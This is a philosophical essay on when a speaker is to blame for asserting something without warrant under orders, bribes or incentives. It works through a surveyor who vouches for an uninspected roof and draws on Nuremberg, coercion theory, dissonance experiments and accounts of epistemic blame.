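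The Nuremberg tribunal tried Hans Fritzsche, a radio commentator and official in Goebbels's propaganda ministry, who had told listeners that no German U-boat was near the liner *Athenia* when it sank. In the judgment, which TracesOfWar reproduces, the judges found that the report was untrue, but that Fritzsche had received it from the German Navy and "had no reason to believe it was untrue". They acquitted him. But a German denazification court sentenced him to nine years' hard labour for "political crimes against the German people", Time magazine reported.

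The tribunal's finding answers the prosecution's charge that he incited war crimes by deliberately falsifying news, but it would not fully answer a listener's complaint that he spoke without warrant. A speaker needs some reason to believe that a claim is true, and having no reason to think it false is not enough. A navy at war has an obvious interest in denying that it sank a passenger ship, and a man who worked in propaganda was well placed to see that.

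### Speaking for the firm

A spokesperson speaks for somebody else, whom philosophers call the principal. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig explains how her words can commit the principal as if he had spoken himself. He must have authorised her to speak for him, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know that she has the role. He can then assert something through her while he is asleep, or even after his death.

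On Ludwig's account, nobody expects a spokesperson to believe what she says for her principal, or to have evidence for it. She is sincere as long as she believes she is saying what the principal wants to say. In one of Ludwig's examples, a spokesman said on President Nixon's behalf that nobody had put a certain decision before the president. The spokesman may well have thought this was false. Ludwig says that, if so, Nixon rather than the spokesman was responsible for knowingly spreading a falsehood.

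Suppose the surveyor hands the family a letter from her firm and says, "The firm has asked me to read you this." The family then has to ask how the firm knows, not how she knows. If nobody at the firm has inspected the roof, the firm has violated the norm of assertion and she has not. But if the family asks her, as their surveyor, whether the roof is safe, and she recites the firm's line as her own opinion, the assertion is hers. The family does not know that she is speaking for anyone else, so Ludwig's condition about the audience is not met, even if her manager has privately authorised her to speak for the firm.

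Spokespeople also switch between speaking for their principal and speaking for themselves. Ludwig describes a television interview with Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a spokeswoman for President Trump, about his claim that Obama had tapped his phones. Asked whether Trump accepted Obama's denial, she said that she herself was "just not buying that" and that she could not speak for the president. Viewers could take her scepticism for the administration's view, but the administration could still deny that it was. A surveyor who reads out the firm's letter and adds, "I'd sleep under it myself," does something similar. The firm can disown the remark because it went beyond her instructions, but she cannot, because she was speaking for herself. Ludwig suggests, however, that a principal who hears of such a remark and says nothing may count as endorsing it.

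Philosophers disagree about what a firm does when it speaks. In *Group assertion*, Lackey argues that the group itself makes the assertion, and can do so even when no individual does. Ludwig denies that groups are agents, so he thinks a spokesperson's words commit the members jointly to acting on what she says. On his view, a chess club can sincerely announce that a library meets all its requirements for a venue, even if no member believes this, as long as a majority voted that it meets each one separately. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili (2023) criticises Lackey's account for failing to separate assertions from other speech acts, and proposes that a group must commit itself to a claim in order to assert it. Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the standard division of group assertions into those that members coordinate and those that a spokesperson makes.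 On any of these accounts, a firm has no grounds for calling a roof safe if nobody has looked at it or at any report.

### The spokesperson who knows

Ludwig's verdict on the Nixon case is right about who lied, but the spokesman may still be to blame for something other than lying. A courier who knowingly delivers poison has not poisoned anyone himself, but he has helped somebody else to do it. Likewise, a surveyor who reads out the letter knowing that nobody has inspected the roof does not violate the norm of assertion, because the claim is the firm's, but she is still to blame for helping the firm to mislead the family.

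How much blame a speaker shares for a statement she delivers under instruction depends on what her participation adds. A court interpreter who translates testimony she knows to be false does nothing wrong, because everyone understands that she translates whatever the witness says, and trials would be impossible if she didn't. A press officer has less of an excuse, since she can refuse to deliver a particular statement. A surveyor has even less if she reads a family her firm's letter making a baseless claim about their roof. If the firm sent her instead of a receptionist because the family would trust a surveyor, her own credibility helps persuade them, even though the letter is the firm's. She also knows that they may sleep under the roof. If she only suspects that the claim is baseless, she is still at fault if she doesn't ask the firm about it before reading the letter.

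So delegation moves responsibility for the assertion to the firm, but it leaves the surveyor responsible for her part in delivering it.

### The teacher who does not believe in evolution

Some people who say what their job requires without believing it seem to do nothing wrong. Lackey used such cases in 2007 to argue against the knowledge norm. In one of them, Stella is a devout Christian who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds. Her faith leads her to reject evolution, but she recognises that the scientific evidence for it is overwhelming and thinks that a teacher should present what the evidence supports. She therefore tells her class that human beings evolved from an earlier species. This is a selfless assertion, like that of the doctor who could not believe that her old teacher was dying.

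Some defenders of the knowledge norm answer that Stella breaks it but has a more important reason to speak, as the man shouting on the station platform does. Others say that she is presenting a body of accepted findings rather than asserting them in the full sense, and so commits herself to less. A third possibility is to weaken the norm so that a speaker need only be in a *position* to know what she says. Stella is in that position, since only her faith keeps her from believing what her evidence shows.

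None of these answers helps a surveyor who says "I was only doing my job, like Stella." Stella has evidence for what she teaches, even though she doesn't believe it. The careless surveyor believes the claim without having the evidence, and a surveyor who obeys "Just tell them it's safe" may lack both. Stella's disbelief seems not to matter because her pupils learn what biologists have good reason to think, whereas the family learns what the manager would like them to think. The school's instruction doesn't make Stella's lesson proper either. If the school board ordered her to teach that the Earth is six thousand years old, she could say it with complete sincerity and still have no warrant.

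### Superior orders

The instruction "Just tell them it's safe" gives the surveyor no evidence and does not make her a spokesperson, but she might still plead the order itself as a defence. International criminal law has dealt with a similar plea from soldiers and officials since the Second World War. In 1950 the International Law Commission's *Nuremberg Principles* summarised the law the Nuremberg tribunal had applied. Under Principle IV, a person who acted on the order of his government or a superior is still responsible under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The tribunal's charter had been stricter, and one member of the Commission observed that it allowed an order only to mitigate the punishment (International Law Commission 1950).

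The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, is slightly more lenient. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* quotes its Article 33, under which an order relieves a person of responsibility only if all of these conditions hold:

- He was under a legal obligation to obey the order.
- He did not know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not manifestly unlawful.

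Under the article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. Lawyers still dispute whether there should be such a defence. Yoram Dinstein argued until the end of his life that there should not, according to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). The court has said little about the defence. The Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* notes that the court first discussed it in three pages near the end of an 822-page judgment.

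In *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, Vallini (2026) denies that an order ever justifies a crime, but thinks it can excuse one through a mistake of fact, a mistake of law or duress. He treats instinctive obedience as the basis of a separate defence. Most of this carries over to speech. If an order misleads the surveyor about the roof or is backed by a threat, the mistake or the threat excuses her, if anything does. Instinctive obedience is less relevant to someone who has a car journey to think about what she will say.

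The conditions in Article 33 fit speech less well. An employment contract may oblige the surveyor to visit the family, but it can hardly oblige her to mislead them. Her ignorance also differs from a soldier's. A soldier ordered to shell a building may be unable to tell whether the order is lawful, because his commanders have the intelligence about who is inside. The surveyor can tell that she hasn't been on the roof and that her manager hasn't mentioned anyone who has. For speech, the counterpart of a manifestly unlawful order is an instruction to assert something for which the speaker can see she has no grounds, as "Just tell them it's safe" usually is.

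### Whether obeying could be right

David Estlund disagrees with the claim that orders never justify. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, he argues that under the right conditions a soldier is morally obliged to obey ordinary commands, including commands to kill, even when the war is unjust. He compares the soldier to a jailer who must carry out a fair court's sentence even though the prisoner is innocent. For this obligation to hold, the state must have decided on war through an honest and competent process for judging whether the war is just. Estlund thinks that real declarations of war have often lacked the authority such a process gives.

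*Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) objects that Estlund has no adequate way to separate the seriously wrong orders that bind a soldier from those that do not. In *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025), Estlund defends Massimo Renzo's version of the argument and notes that a duty to obey can exist and still be outweighed.

Some speakers are in the jailer's position. The foreman of a jury that decides by majority must announce "Guilty" even if he voted to acquit, and an official may have to state her agency's finding when she privately thinks it mistaken. They are right to speak because a good procedure produced the verdict or finding. But everyone understands that they are speaking for a body, and the procedure is itself evidence, so they are delegates with some warrant for what they say. When a manager who has asked nobody about a roof orders someone to say it is safe, no such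 procedure supports the statement.

The comparison with the jailer has another weakness, which matters even more for speech. The prisoner lives under the court's authority, which gives some basis for telling him to accept an honest mistake, but the enemy soldiers do not live under the authority of the state that attacks them. Similarly, the family never agreed to let the surveyor's firm decide what they should believe about the roof. The surveyor's duty to her employer gives her a reason to speak, but that reason is weak compared with the danger to the family, and the duty gives her no warrant for what she says.

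A speaker who obeys her manager's instruction to assert something without adequate warrant may still be less to blame than he is. Kutz asks separately whether a soldier was obliged to follow an order, whether he is culpable for what he did and whether a court could legitimately punish him. The answers can also differ from one another for a speaker. A trainee in her first week may be used to assuming that her manager knows more than he says, which is some mitigation that a partner in the firm would not have.

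### Whether hearers discount assigned words

An instruction would do less harm if hearers who knew about it stopped taking the speaker's words as a sign of her beliefs. *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) tested whether hearers make this adjustment. In the first experiment, 51 students at Duke University read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly from another student's exam. Some learned that the writer had chosen the side, and others that the exam question had assigned it. They estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

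The second experiment replaced the exam with a college debate in which the team's adviser might assign the side. The third used tape-recorded speeches for or against racial segregation by a Northern or a Southern student. Listeners rated the speaker's attitude on a scale from 15 (for segregation) to 105 (against). The speaker had been given a list of arguments, so listeners had no need to assume he had thought of them himself. In each pair of averages below, the first is for a speech supporting Castro or opposing segregation, and the second is for a speech on the other side.

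| Experiment | Participants compared | Speaker chose the side | Someone assigned the side | Share of the gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam essay | 51 | 59.6 and 17.4 | 44.1 and 22.9 | 50% |
| Castro, debate | 60 | 57.7 and 22.9 | 41.3 and 23.7 | 51% |
| Segregation, Northern speaker | 62 | 90.1 and 37.7 | 89.5 and 59.7 | 57% |
| Segregation, Southern speaker | 59 | 80.8 and 28.9 | 73.2 and 47.9 | 49% |

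Participants discounted assigned opinions by only about half, even though they knew the opinions were assigned. In the debate experiment, those who read an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom of choice at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some participants had to write an assigned speech themselves before judging the debater, but this made no systematic difference.

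Psychologists call this tendency the correspondence bias, and later work supports the basic finding. In 2018, the Many Labs 2 project successfully repeated a later essay experiment, according to *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. Scopelliti and colleagues found in *Correspondence Bias* that people who show the bias more strongly are also more likely to believe coerced confessions.

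It is less clear that the tendency is a mistake. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) argue that the classic results fit unbiased reasoning about probabilities. If some people refuse to argue for a view they reject, or argue for it badly, a fluent speech for an assigned view is some evidence that the speaker holds it. Jones and Harris themselves pointed out that their speakers could have refused and had some freedom in how to make the case. They expected the effect to disappear if a speaker merely read out a text under very strong constraints.

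That prediction favours the surveyor who reads the firm's letter word for word over one who puts its message in her own words. However, the participants were judging what a speaker believed, not whether he had evidence. They also all knew about the assignment, whereas the family may not know about the manager's call. Even if the surveyor tells them about it, they may reason that a surveyor would have refused to call a dangerous roof safe. Saying "My manager asked me to tell you it's safe" therefore gives them little warning, and she should add that she has not inspected the roof.

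## Speaking for reward

Suppose that, instead of threatening the surveyor with a gun, the seller offers her £5,000 to tell the family that the roof is safe. She knows that she has not inspected it, but she takes the money and tells them it is safe. Few people would excuse her, although £5,000 may sway her more than many threats would.

The usual explanation is that asking someone to forgo a gain demands less of her than asking her to suffer a loss. A surveyor who turns down a bribe only forgoes a gain, whereas one who defies an arsonist may lose her office. We can therefore fairly expect people to resist bribes more often than threats.

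This explanation suits the view that a threat excuses when others could not reasonably expect the speaker to resist it. Someone who thinks that strong pressure excuses by itself cannot use it, because temptation is pressure too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* makes this objection, citing what people have done for fame, wealth or love. Hawley mentions "irresistible bribes" among the pressures on speakers, but few bribes are literally irresistible. Someone who says "I couldn't resist" usually means that she wanted the money more than she wanted to be honest, much as Austin's diner wanted a second portion of dessert. She also did not do what a careful speaker would have done, so she lacks Williamson's kind of excuse.

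### Telling an offer from a threat

The same sum can look like a gain or a loss. One firm pays its surveyors £45,000 a year and adds £5,000 if they call enough roofs safe. Another pays £50,000 and deducts £5,000 if they don't. At either firm, a surveyor who refuses to guess earns £45,000, but the first seems to be making her an offer and the second seems to be threatening her.

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion* gives the standard test, which compares a proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and otherwise it is an offer. A robber who says "Your money or your life" is making a threat, because people who keep their money normally keep their lives as well. A travel agent who gives holidays only to people who pay is making an offer, because people don't normally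 get free holidays.

The word "normal" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. Kiener's *Coercion* calls these the statistical and moral baselines, and quotes Nozick's example of the difference. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, and one day says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

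This solution sometimes favours the statistical baseline. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, discusses another of Nozick's examples, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands an unpleasant task as well. Morally, the dealer should perhaps supply nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick counts the new demand as a threat. Harry Frankfurt objected that a test based on what usually happens would turn every price rise into a threat. Alan Wertheimer instead uses the moral baseline, so that someone makes a threat if he proposes to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be. The threat coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in.

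The two firms show why the choice of baseline matters. If the second firm's contract promises £50,000 for honest work, the deduction would violate the surveyor's rights, and she faces a real, though fairly mild, threat. Suppose everyone at the first firm has received the bonus for years and has taken out a mortgage relying on it. Losing the bonus would leave a surveyor worse off than usual, and she prefers the usual arrangement, so it counts as a threat under Nozick's test. It does not under Wertheimer's, since she has no right to be paid for verdicts she can't support. Wertheimer's answer seems better when she is asking to be excused, because a family that moved in under a rotten beam need not sympathise with her fear of losing money she received only for giving such verdicts.

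### Offers that may coerce

Some philosophers think that offers can coerce too. In one of Zimmerman's examples, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on a remote island and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job. The man would rather take the job than starve, so this is a genuine offer. Zimmerman thinks it is also coercive, because the owner is actively preventing the man from getting a job on the mainland, which he would much prefer. If the island's only other factory owner finds the man first and offers him the same terms, she exploits him but does not coerce him.

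Suppose the seller has spread lies that drove away all the surveyor's other clients, and he now offers her £5,000. On Zimmerman's account, the offer is coercive, but if she had lost her clients in a recession, the same offer would only exploit her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement over whether such an offer coerces may be largely verbal, since what coerces the recipient is whatever the other person did to keep her from a better position. The lies certainly make the seller more blameworthy. It is less clear that they make the surveyor less blameworthy, because she is equally short of money in both cases. Zimmerman accepts that a storm can leave a man just as unfree to look for better work as a kidnapper can.

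Joel Feinberg thinks an offer coerces someone if she "has no choice" but to accept it or suffer an unacceptable consequence, even if the person making the offer did not cause her difficulties. In his example, which Kiener reports, a millionaire will pay for the treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she has sex with him. On Feinberg's account, coercion depends on how much pressure the recipient feels, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that extremely tempting offers would then be coercive too.

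Calling an offer coercive does not settle whether it excuses anyone. Kiener points out that a threat to break someone's windows unless she kills a person may be coercion in the sense of wrongful interference, but it hardly reduces her blame for the killing. The millionaire's offer may invalidate the woman's consent, which protects her from him. A surveyor who wants an excuse is asking for something different, because what she agreed to do harms someone else.

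### Someone who needs the money to live

A desperate speaker is the hardest case for the usual explanation. Suppose the surveyor's daughter will die without a medicine that costs £5,000, and the surveyor has no savings and nobody to borrow from. Refusing the seller's offer would leave her no worse off than she was before he made it, but her daughter would still be dying. We could not reasonably expect her to let the girl die just because the threat comes from an illness rather than a gunman.

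So it is usually fair to ask someone to refuse a bribe, but only because people who refuse bribes usually have a tolerable life to go back to. When they don't, they may have the same excuse as someone under threat. But the excuse comes from the need, not the reward. If the seller offered £20,000, the extra £15,000 would not improve the surveyor's excuse. If he offered her a sports car that she could not sell, she would have no excuse, however ill her daughter was.

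As with a threat, much depends on the harm to other people and on the alternatives. She may well be justified in vouching for the roof of a garden shed to get the medicine. If she vouches for the roof over the family's bedrooms, she probably does wrong, though few parents could blame her for it. Unlike a hostage, she is free of the seller's hold once she has paid for the medicine, and she can ring the family that evening to tell them that she never inspected the roof. If she keeps quiet because she would rather not return the money, her daughter's illness no longer excuses her.

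It is hard to say how badly a speaker must need the money. Zimmerman cites Daniel Lyons's remark that some needs come from sheer greed, and concludes that the notion of need is too elastic to give a precise criterion. A surveyor who "needs" £5,000 for the mortgage on her holiday cottage is in no danger. The case is harder if she needs the money for rent, particularly if she has children and would lose her home. She is then in much the same position as a surveyor whom the seller threatens with dismissal, and her need probably reduces her blame for what she says about the bedrooms without removing it.

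### When guessing pays

A reward can encourage people to speak without warrant even if it goes only to those who are right. Suppose that in her professional exam the surveyor has to mark roofs in photographs as "safe" or "unsafe". She gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. If she is 60% confident that a roof is safe, marking it "safe" gets her 0.6 points on average, while leaving it blank gets her nothing. Under this scheme, which quizzes and many tests of language models also use, guessing always scores better on average than leaving a blank.

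Now suppose that she loses 3 points for a wrong answer. At 60% confidence, her expected score from answering is (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6, so she should leave the answer blank.

In general, let *p* be the probability that her answer is right and *k* the penalty for a wrong one. Answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average and a blank earns 0, so answering has the higher average score when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

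| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 90% |

An examiner can also discourage guessing by giving *s* points for "I don't know", which raises the threshold for answering to (*k* + *s*)/(1 + *k*). For example, with no penalty for a wrong answer and half a point for "I don't know", answering raises a candidate's expected score only if she is more than 50% confident. The formula has the same form as Littlejohn's threshold for an excuse, with the examiner's points in place of the wrongness of each mistake. But a high threshold does not guarantee warrant, because an overconfident candidate who feels 95% sure will answer even when the penalty is 9 points, although her evidence may be poor.

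Payment for work can have the same effect. Suppose the surveyor's firm pays her £300 for each "safe" verdict and nothing for any other. Four in five roofs are sound. If she calls an unsound roof safe, there is a one in ten chance that somebody finds out, which would cost her £10,000. An inspection always shows whether a roof is sound, but it takes an afternoon that is worth £150 to her.

- If she says "safe" without looking, she receives £300 and can expect to lose 0.2 × 0.1 × £10,000 = £200, which leaves £100.
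- If she inspects the roof and says "safe" only when it is, she can expect to receive 0.8 × £300 = £240. After she subtracts the cost of the afternoon, this leaves £90.

She earns slightly more by guessing. If the chance that somebody finds out rose from 10% to 15%, guessing would earn her nothing on average, and she would do better to fetch the ladder.

### Whether a guess that pays is also permissible

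There is a good argument that candidates may guess in the exam. The examiners chose the rules and know what they encourage, and a wrong answer about a roof in a photograph puts nobody in danger. A ban that only honest candidates obeyed would also be unfair to them. If two candidates each know 60 answers out of 100 and have an even chance of guessing each of the others correctly, the one who guesses can expect 80 points, while the one who leaves blanks gets 60.

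The surveyor might defend her working practices in the same way. Her firm designed the bonus, her colleagues all guess, and she would earn less than they do if she alone inspected every roof. She might add that if the scheme produces bad verdicts, the firm should change it.

However, the argument about the exam depends on the examiners having accepted the guessing and bearing its results themselves. Here the family bears the results, but it has not accepted the guessing and probably hasn't heard of the bonus. Like the seller's £5,000, the bonus is no evidence about the roof. Guessing is also rational only if she considers just her own income. If calling an unsound roof safe does £50,000 worth of harm to the people underneath it, each guess costs them £10,000 on average, and she imposes that cost for an extra £10. The firm is to blame for offering the bonus, but that does not make her less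 to blame for guessing.

So a scheme that rewards guessing can make it permissible when the people who receive the answers have agreed to the scheme and bear the consequences of mistakes. If other people will rely on the answers, the speaker's gain doesn't justify guessing. The surveyor might still be less to blame if nobody who inspected roofs could earn enough at her firm to live on.

### Whether an exam answer is an assertion

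One could also defend the candidate by nullification, denying that she asserts anything when she marks a roof "safe". Everyone involved knows that candidates guess, and an examiner who asked "How do you know?" would have misunderstood the exercise. She is like the game-show contestant whom the host tells to guess.

A reader who knows the scoring rules can learn a good deal from an answer even if it is not an assertion, just as one can from a large bet. With a penalty of 9 points, a sensible candidate answers only if she is at least 90% confident, and many ordinary assertions are no better supported. But it would be odd if raising the penalty gradually turned guesses into assertions. If she gets the answer wrong, she loses 9 points, and this penalty takes the place of any complaint that she should not have said it if she didn't know. A surveyor who pays the family compensation, however, still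 has to answer for what she told them.

Nullification therefore seems right for the exam, but it does not extend to every reward that people know about. Suppose the firm prints on its letterhead that its surveyors receive £300 for each roof they call safe. A sensible family would trust its surveyor less, but they would still take her to be telling them that the roof is safe, and they would be right to ask, "How do you know?" A known motive makes a speaker less credible, but it does not turn her words into a guess unless everyone also understands that she is there to guess.

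### Whether people come to believe what they are paid to say

A surveyor who guesses for a single bonus knows she is guessing, but ten years of bonuses may change her. Suppose she gives 40 verdicts a year, and by the end she no longer climbs up to inspect the roofs. When the family asks about theirs, she doesn't think about the £300. She says "The roof is safe" because she believes it, and she would say the same to a friend who paid her nothing. The bonus no longer tempts her, but she may plead that years of bonuses made her someone who believes her own guesses.

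*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports an experiment on whether payment can change belief in this way. Male students at Stanford University spent an hour on two tedious tasks. For the first half hour they repeatedly filled a tray with 12 spools and emptied it, and for the second they turned 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to stand in for an absent assistant and tell the next participant, actually a student working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been enjoyable and exciting. Afterwards an interviewer, supposedly unconnected with the experiment, asked every student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

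| Condition | Students | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Told nobody the tasks were enjoyable | 20 | −0.45 |
| Said so for $1 | 20 | +1.35 |
| Said so for $20 | 20 | −0.05 |

The students who received $1 rated the tasks significantly higher than either of the other groups. Festinger and Carlsmith explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A student who says that a dull task was fun can tell himself that he said it for the $20, but $1 is hardly a reason, so a student who received $1 relieves the discomfort by deciding that the task was fairly enjoyable. If they are right, a surveyor with a small bonus is more likely to end up believing what she says than one with a large bonus.

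The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It compared groups of 20, but Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the results of another 11 students, 7 from the $1 condition and 4 from the $20 condition. Some of the 11 had refused the job, admitted to the next participant that the work was boring, or asked for her telephone number so they could explain. These students may have been the least likely to persuade themselves that they enjoyed the work, so excluding more of them from the $1 group could have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

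Later researchers asked participants to write essays against their own opinions, and mostly varied how free they felt to refuse rather than how much they were paid. According to dissonance theory, people who choose to write such an essay have less of an excuse for it, so they should change their minds more. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some participants wrote an essay supporting a rise in tuition fees, which went against their own view, after a reminder that they were free to decline. Others were simply told to write it, and a third group chose to write about a neutral topic. The freedom to decline made no significant difference, but participants who argued for higher fees ended up more favourable to them than those who wrote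 the neutral essay.

This study did not vary payment, so it does not directly contradict the result with $1 and $20, but it casts doubt on the idea that people change their minds because they lack a good enough reason for what they said. They may instead persuade themselves by thinking up arguments, an explanation that Festinger and Carlsmith knew from earlier research and considered inconclusive. Under either explanation, a surveyor who has explained to hundreds of families why their roofs are safe could plausibly come to believe it more firmly. Nobody has shown that small bonuses would affect her more than large ones, and an attitude to fees or pegs may shift more easily than a belief about a beam.

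### Responsibility for what rewards have made of a speaker

Even if the bonuses shaped the surveyor's beliefs and habits, philosophers disagree about whether that history affects how much she is to blame. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that it does. On their view, a person is responsible for an action if the process that leads to it is sufficiently responsive to reasons and is her own. She makes it her own over time, by coming to see that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for acting as she does.

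The surveyor probably meets both conditions. She would stop saying "safe" if she noticed a hole in the roof, so her habit responds to some reasons. She has also acted on it for ten years while accepting fees and thanks for her judgement. The result would be different if the seller had hired a hypnotist to give her the same habit in one night. Alfred Mele uses a similar case, in which brainwashers secretly give an easygoing philosopher the values of her hardworking colleague. Many people think the two philosophers are not equally responsible for their long hours, even though their minds now work alike.

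Frankfurt takes the opposite view, that responsibility depends on whether a person identifies with the desires that move her to act, not on how she came to have them. Unchosen circumstances shape everyone's character, and we don't usually excuse people for that reason. If the hypnotised surveyor wholeheartedly approves of calling roofs safe without looking, Frankfurt would hold her responsible from the first morning. He would be more lenient with the surveyor who had ten years of bonuses if her habit disgusts her and she cannot break it.

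Frankfurt's view is hard to accept for the hypnotised surveyor, who could truthfully say the next day that the seller had made her say those words. It is more plausible for a surveyor who cites her bonuses as an excuse. Parents and teachers also form habits by rewarding them, and a person who tells the truth because her parents praised her for it still deserves credit. A history of rewards therefore doesn't excuse anyone by itself. It matters more whether the surveyor knew that the rewards were affecting her and had a chance to resist them.

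That chance depends on what the rewards have changed. If they have taught her to speak without looking, she can discover this at any moment by asking herself when she was last on a roof. But rewards can also affect how a person interprets her evidence. Suppose a surveyor climbs onto every roof, and her firm quietly sends more work to surveyors who report fewer faults. Over the years, without knowing why she is so busy, she learns to see a hairline crack as harmless. When she tells a family that a cracked beam is sound, her error is close to an honest mistake, and the history of rewards is part of her excuse.

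### Tracing the fault to an earlier choice

A speaker who couldn't have done better today may still be to blame for how she became that way. A drunk driver may be unable to stop in time when a child runs into the road, but we blame him because he chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing, since we follow the fault back to an earlier choice. Hawley allows something similar when she says we might hold a person responsible for having a will that was too easily overwhelmed.

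Tracing requires that the earlier choice was blameworthy and that the person could have foreseen roughly where it would lead. Manuel Vargas argued in 2005 that the second condition often fails. In his example, a teenager makes himself more callous to be popular, and decades later, as a manager, he dismisses employees heartlessly. We blame the manager, but a fifteen-year-old could hardly have foreseen the dismissals. One response is that he only needed to foresee that a callous person would hurt people, not whom he would hurt or how.

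The surveyor could easily have foreseen that much. In her first year she knew she was taking £300 for roofs she had not seen, and anybody can predict that a person who skips inspections will get used to skipping them. She did not need to know that this family would ask about this roof. A trainee who joined a firm where nobody owned a ladder, and whose manager taught her that an experienced surveyor could judge a roof from the street, would be much less to blame.

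The surveyor also had later chances to change. If one in five of her 400 roofs was unsound, she wrongly called about 80 roofs safe. If one in ten of those mistakes came to light, she heard from about eight angry families, or roughly one every fifteen months. She might reasonably have put the first complaint down to bad luck. By the eighth, she could keep her sincere belief that roofs are nearly always sound only by ignoring what the families had told her.

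## What an excuse leaves in place

Suppose the surveyor has a complete excuse. The seller held a gun to her head while she told the family by telephone that the roof was safe, and nobody could fairly have expected her to refuse. The family agrees that she is not to blame, but her excuse doesn't settle whether they should sleep under the roof, whether they should believe the next thing she tells them, or what she should do about her false assurance.

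It is not obvious which kind of blame an excuse removes. A family that resents a careless surveyor blames her morally. Some philosophers think people also blame one another epistemically, for believing or asserting things badly, whether or not anyone is wronged.

### Losing other people's trust

In *Epistemic Norms and Epistemic Accountability*, Kauppinen classifies norms by how people hold one another to them. Breaking a law can lead to a fine or prison, and breaking a moral norm to resentment or indignation. Someone who breaks an epistemic norm loses epistemic trust. Other people give less credence to what she says and are less willing to join her in finding things out.

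In Kauppinen's example, Sam announces in the pub that Putin will attack Ukraine with full force before the winter is over. He believes it, but he has no more evidence than anyone else at the table. Nothing depends on what he says, so his friends have no reason to resent him, but they should take his next claim less seriously. Kauppinen thinks this works rather like a sanction, because no self-respecting adult wants others to stop taking her word for things.

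This test casts doubt on some familiar evidence about the norm of assertion. Lackey argues that the patient would rightly resent the oncologist for passing on her colleague's diagnosis, and that the oncologist therefore should not have done so. Williamson says that someone may resent hearing "Your ticket did not win" from a speaker who knows only the odds. Kauppinen replies that resentment is moral blame, so both examples show at most that the speaker broke a moral norm. To show that the speaker broke an epistemic norm, Lackey and Williamson would have to argue that she deserves less trust.

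The test gives an odd result for speakers who know that they lack warrant. Kauppinen distinguishes epistemic trust from practical trust, which is trust that someone will tell you what she really thinks. A liar can be excellent at forming beliefs. The surveyor who takes £5,000 to vouch for a roof she has never seen knows that her evidence is inadequate, and her judgement of roofs is as good as ever. The family should doubt her willingness to share it. By Kauppinen's test she seems to have broken only a moral norm, even though her assertion is bad because she lacks warrant. The distinction matters less to a hearer, who needs a speaker to be both competent and willing to say when she doesn't know.

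### Whether lowered trust is a kind of blame

Kauppinen does not call lowered trust blame. Brown (2018), in *What is epistemic blame?*, thinks epistemic blame is real and can involve anger. Her example is Maud, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance and comes to believe through it that the President is in New York. Maud has no evidence that she has this power and plenty of evidence that clairvoyance is impossible, and the television is showing apparently live pictures of the President in Washington. She dismisses all of it. Her friends may well get angry and ask how she can be so stupid.

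On Brown's account, which adapts George Sher's theory of moral blame, the friends believe that Maud broke an epistemic norm without an excuse, and they wish she had not. This frustrated wish disposes them to be angry and to rebuke her. They do not ask for an apology or compensation, because Maud has not wronged anybody. Brown contrasts her with a developer who believes, against the evidence, that the cladding on a tower block is safe. When a fire kills the residents, he is to blame both epistemically and morally. The careless surveyor is also to blame in both ways.

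Cameron Boult makes trust more central. Heil (2025), in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, explains that on Boult's account people have epistemic relationships, in which they expect one another to be reliable informants and to believe other reliable informants. In Heil's example, Stephen consults a fortune-teller before he buys shares, and his colleague Amari stops trusting his financial advice. Boult would say that Amari blames Stephen if she stops trusting his advice because she judges that he has culpably damaged their epistemic relationship.

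In *Scepticism about epistemic blame*, Smartt (2023) thinks we should give up the idea of epistemic blame. In his view, evaluating someone's reasoning as bad already does everything epistemic blame is supposed to do, and no theory explains what gives it its force. In *Epistemic Blame Isn't Relationship Modification*, Piovarchy objects that Boult's account cannot distinguish blameworthy people from people with an excuse.

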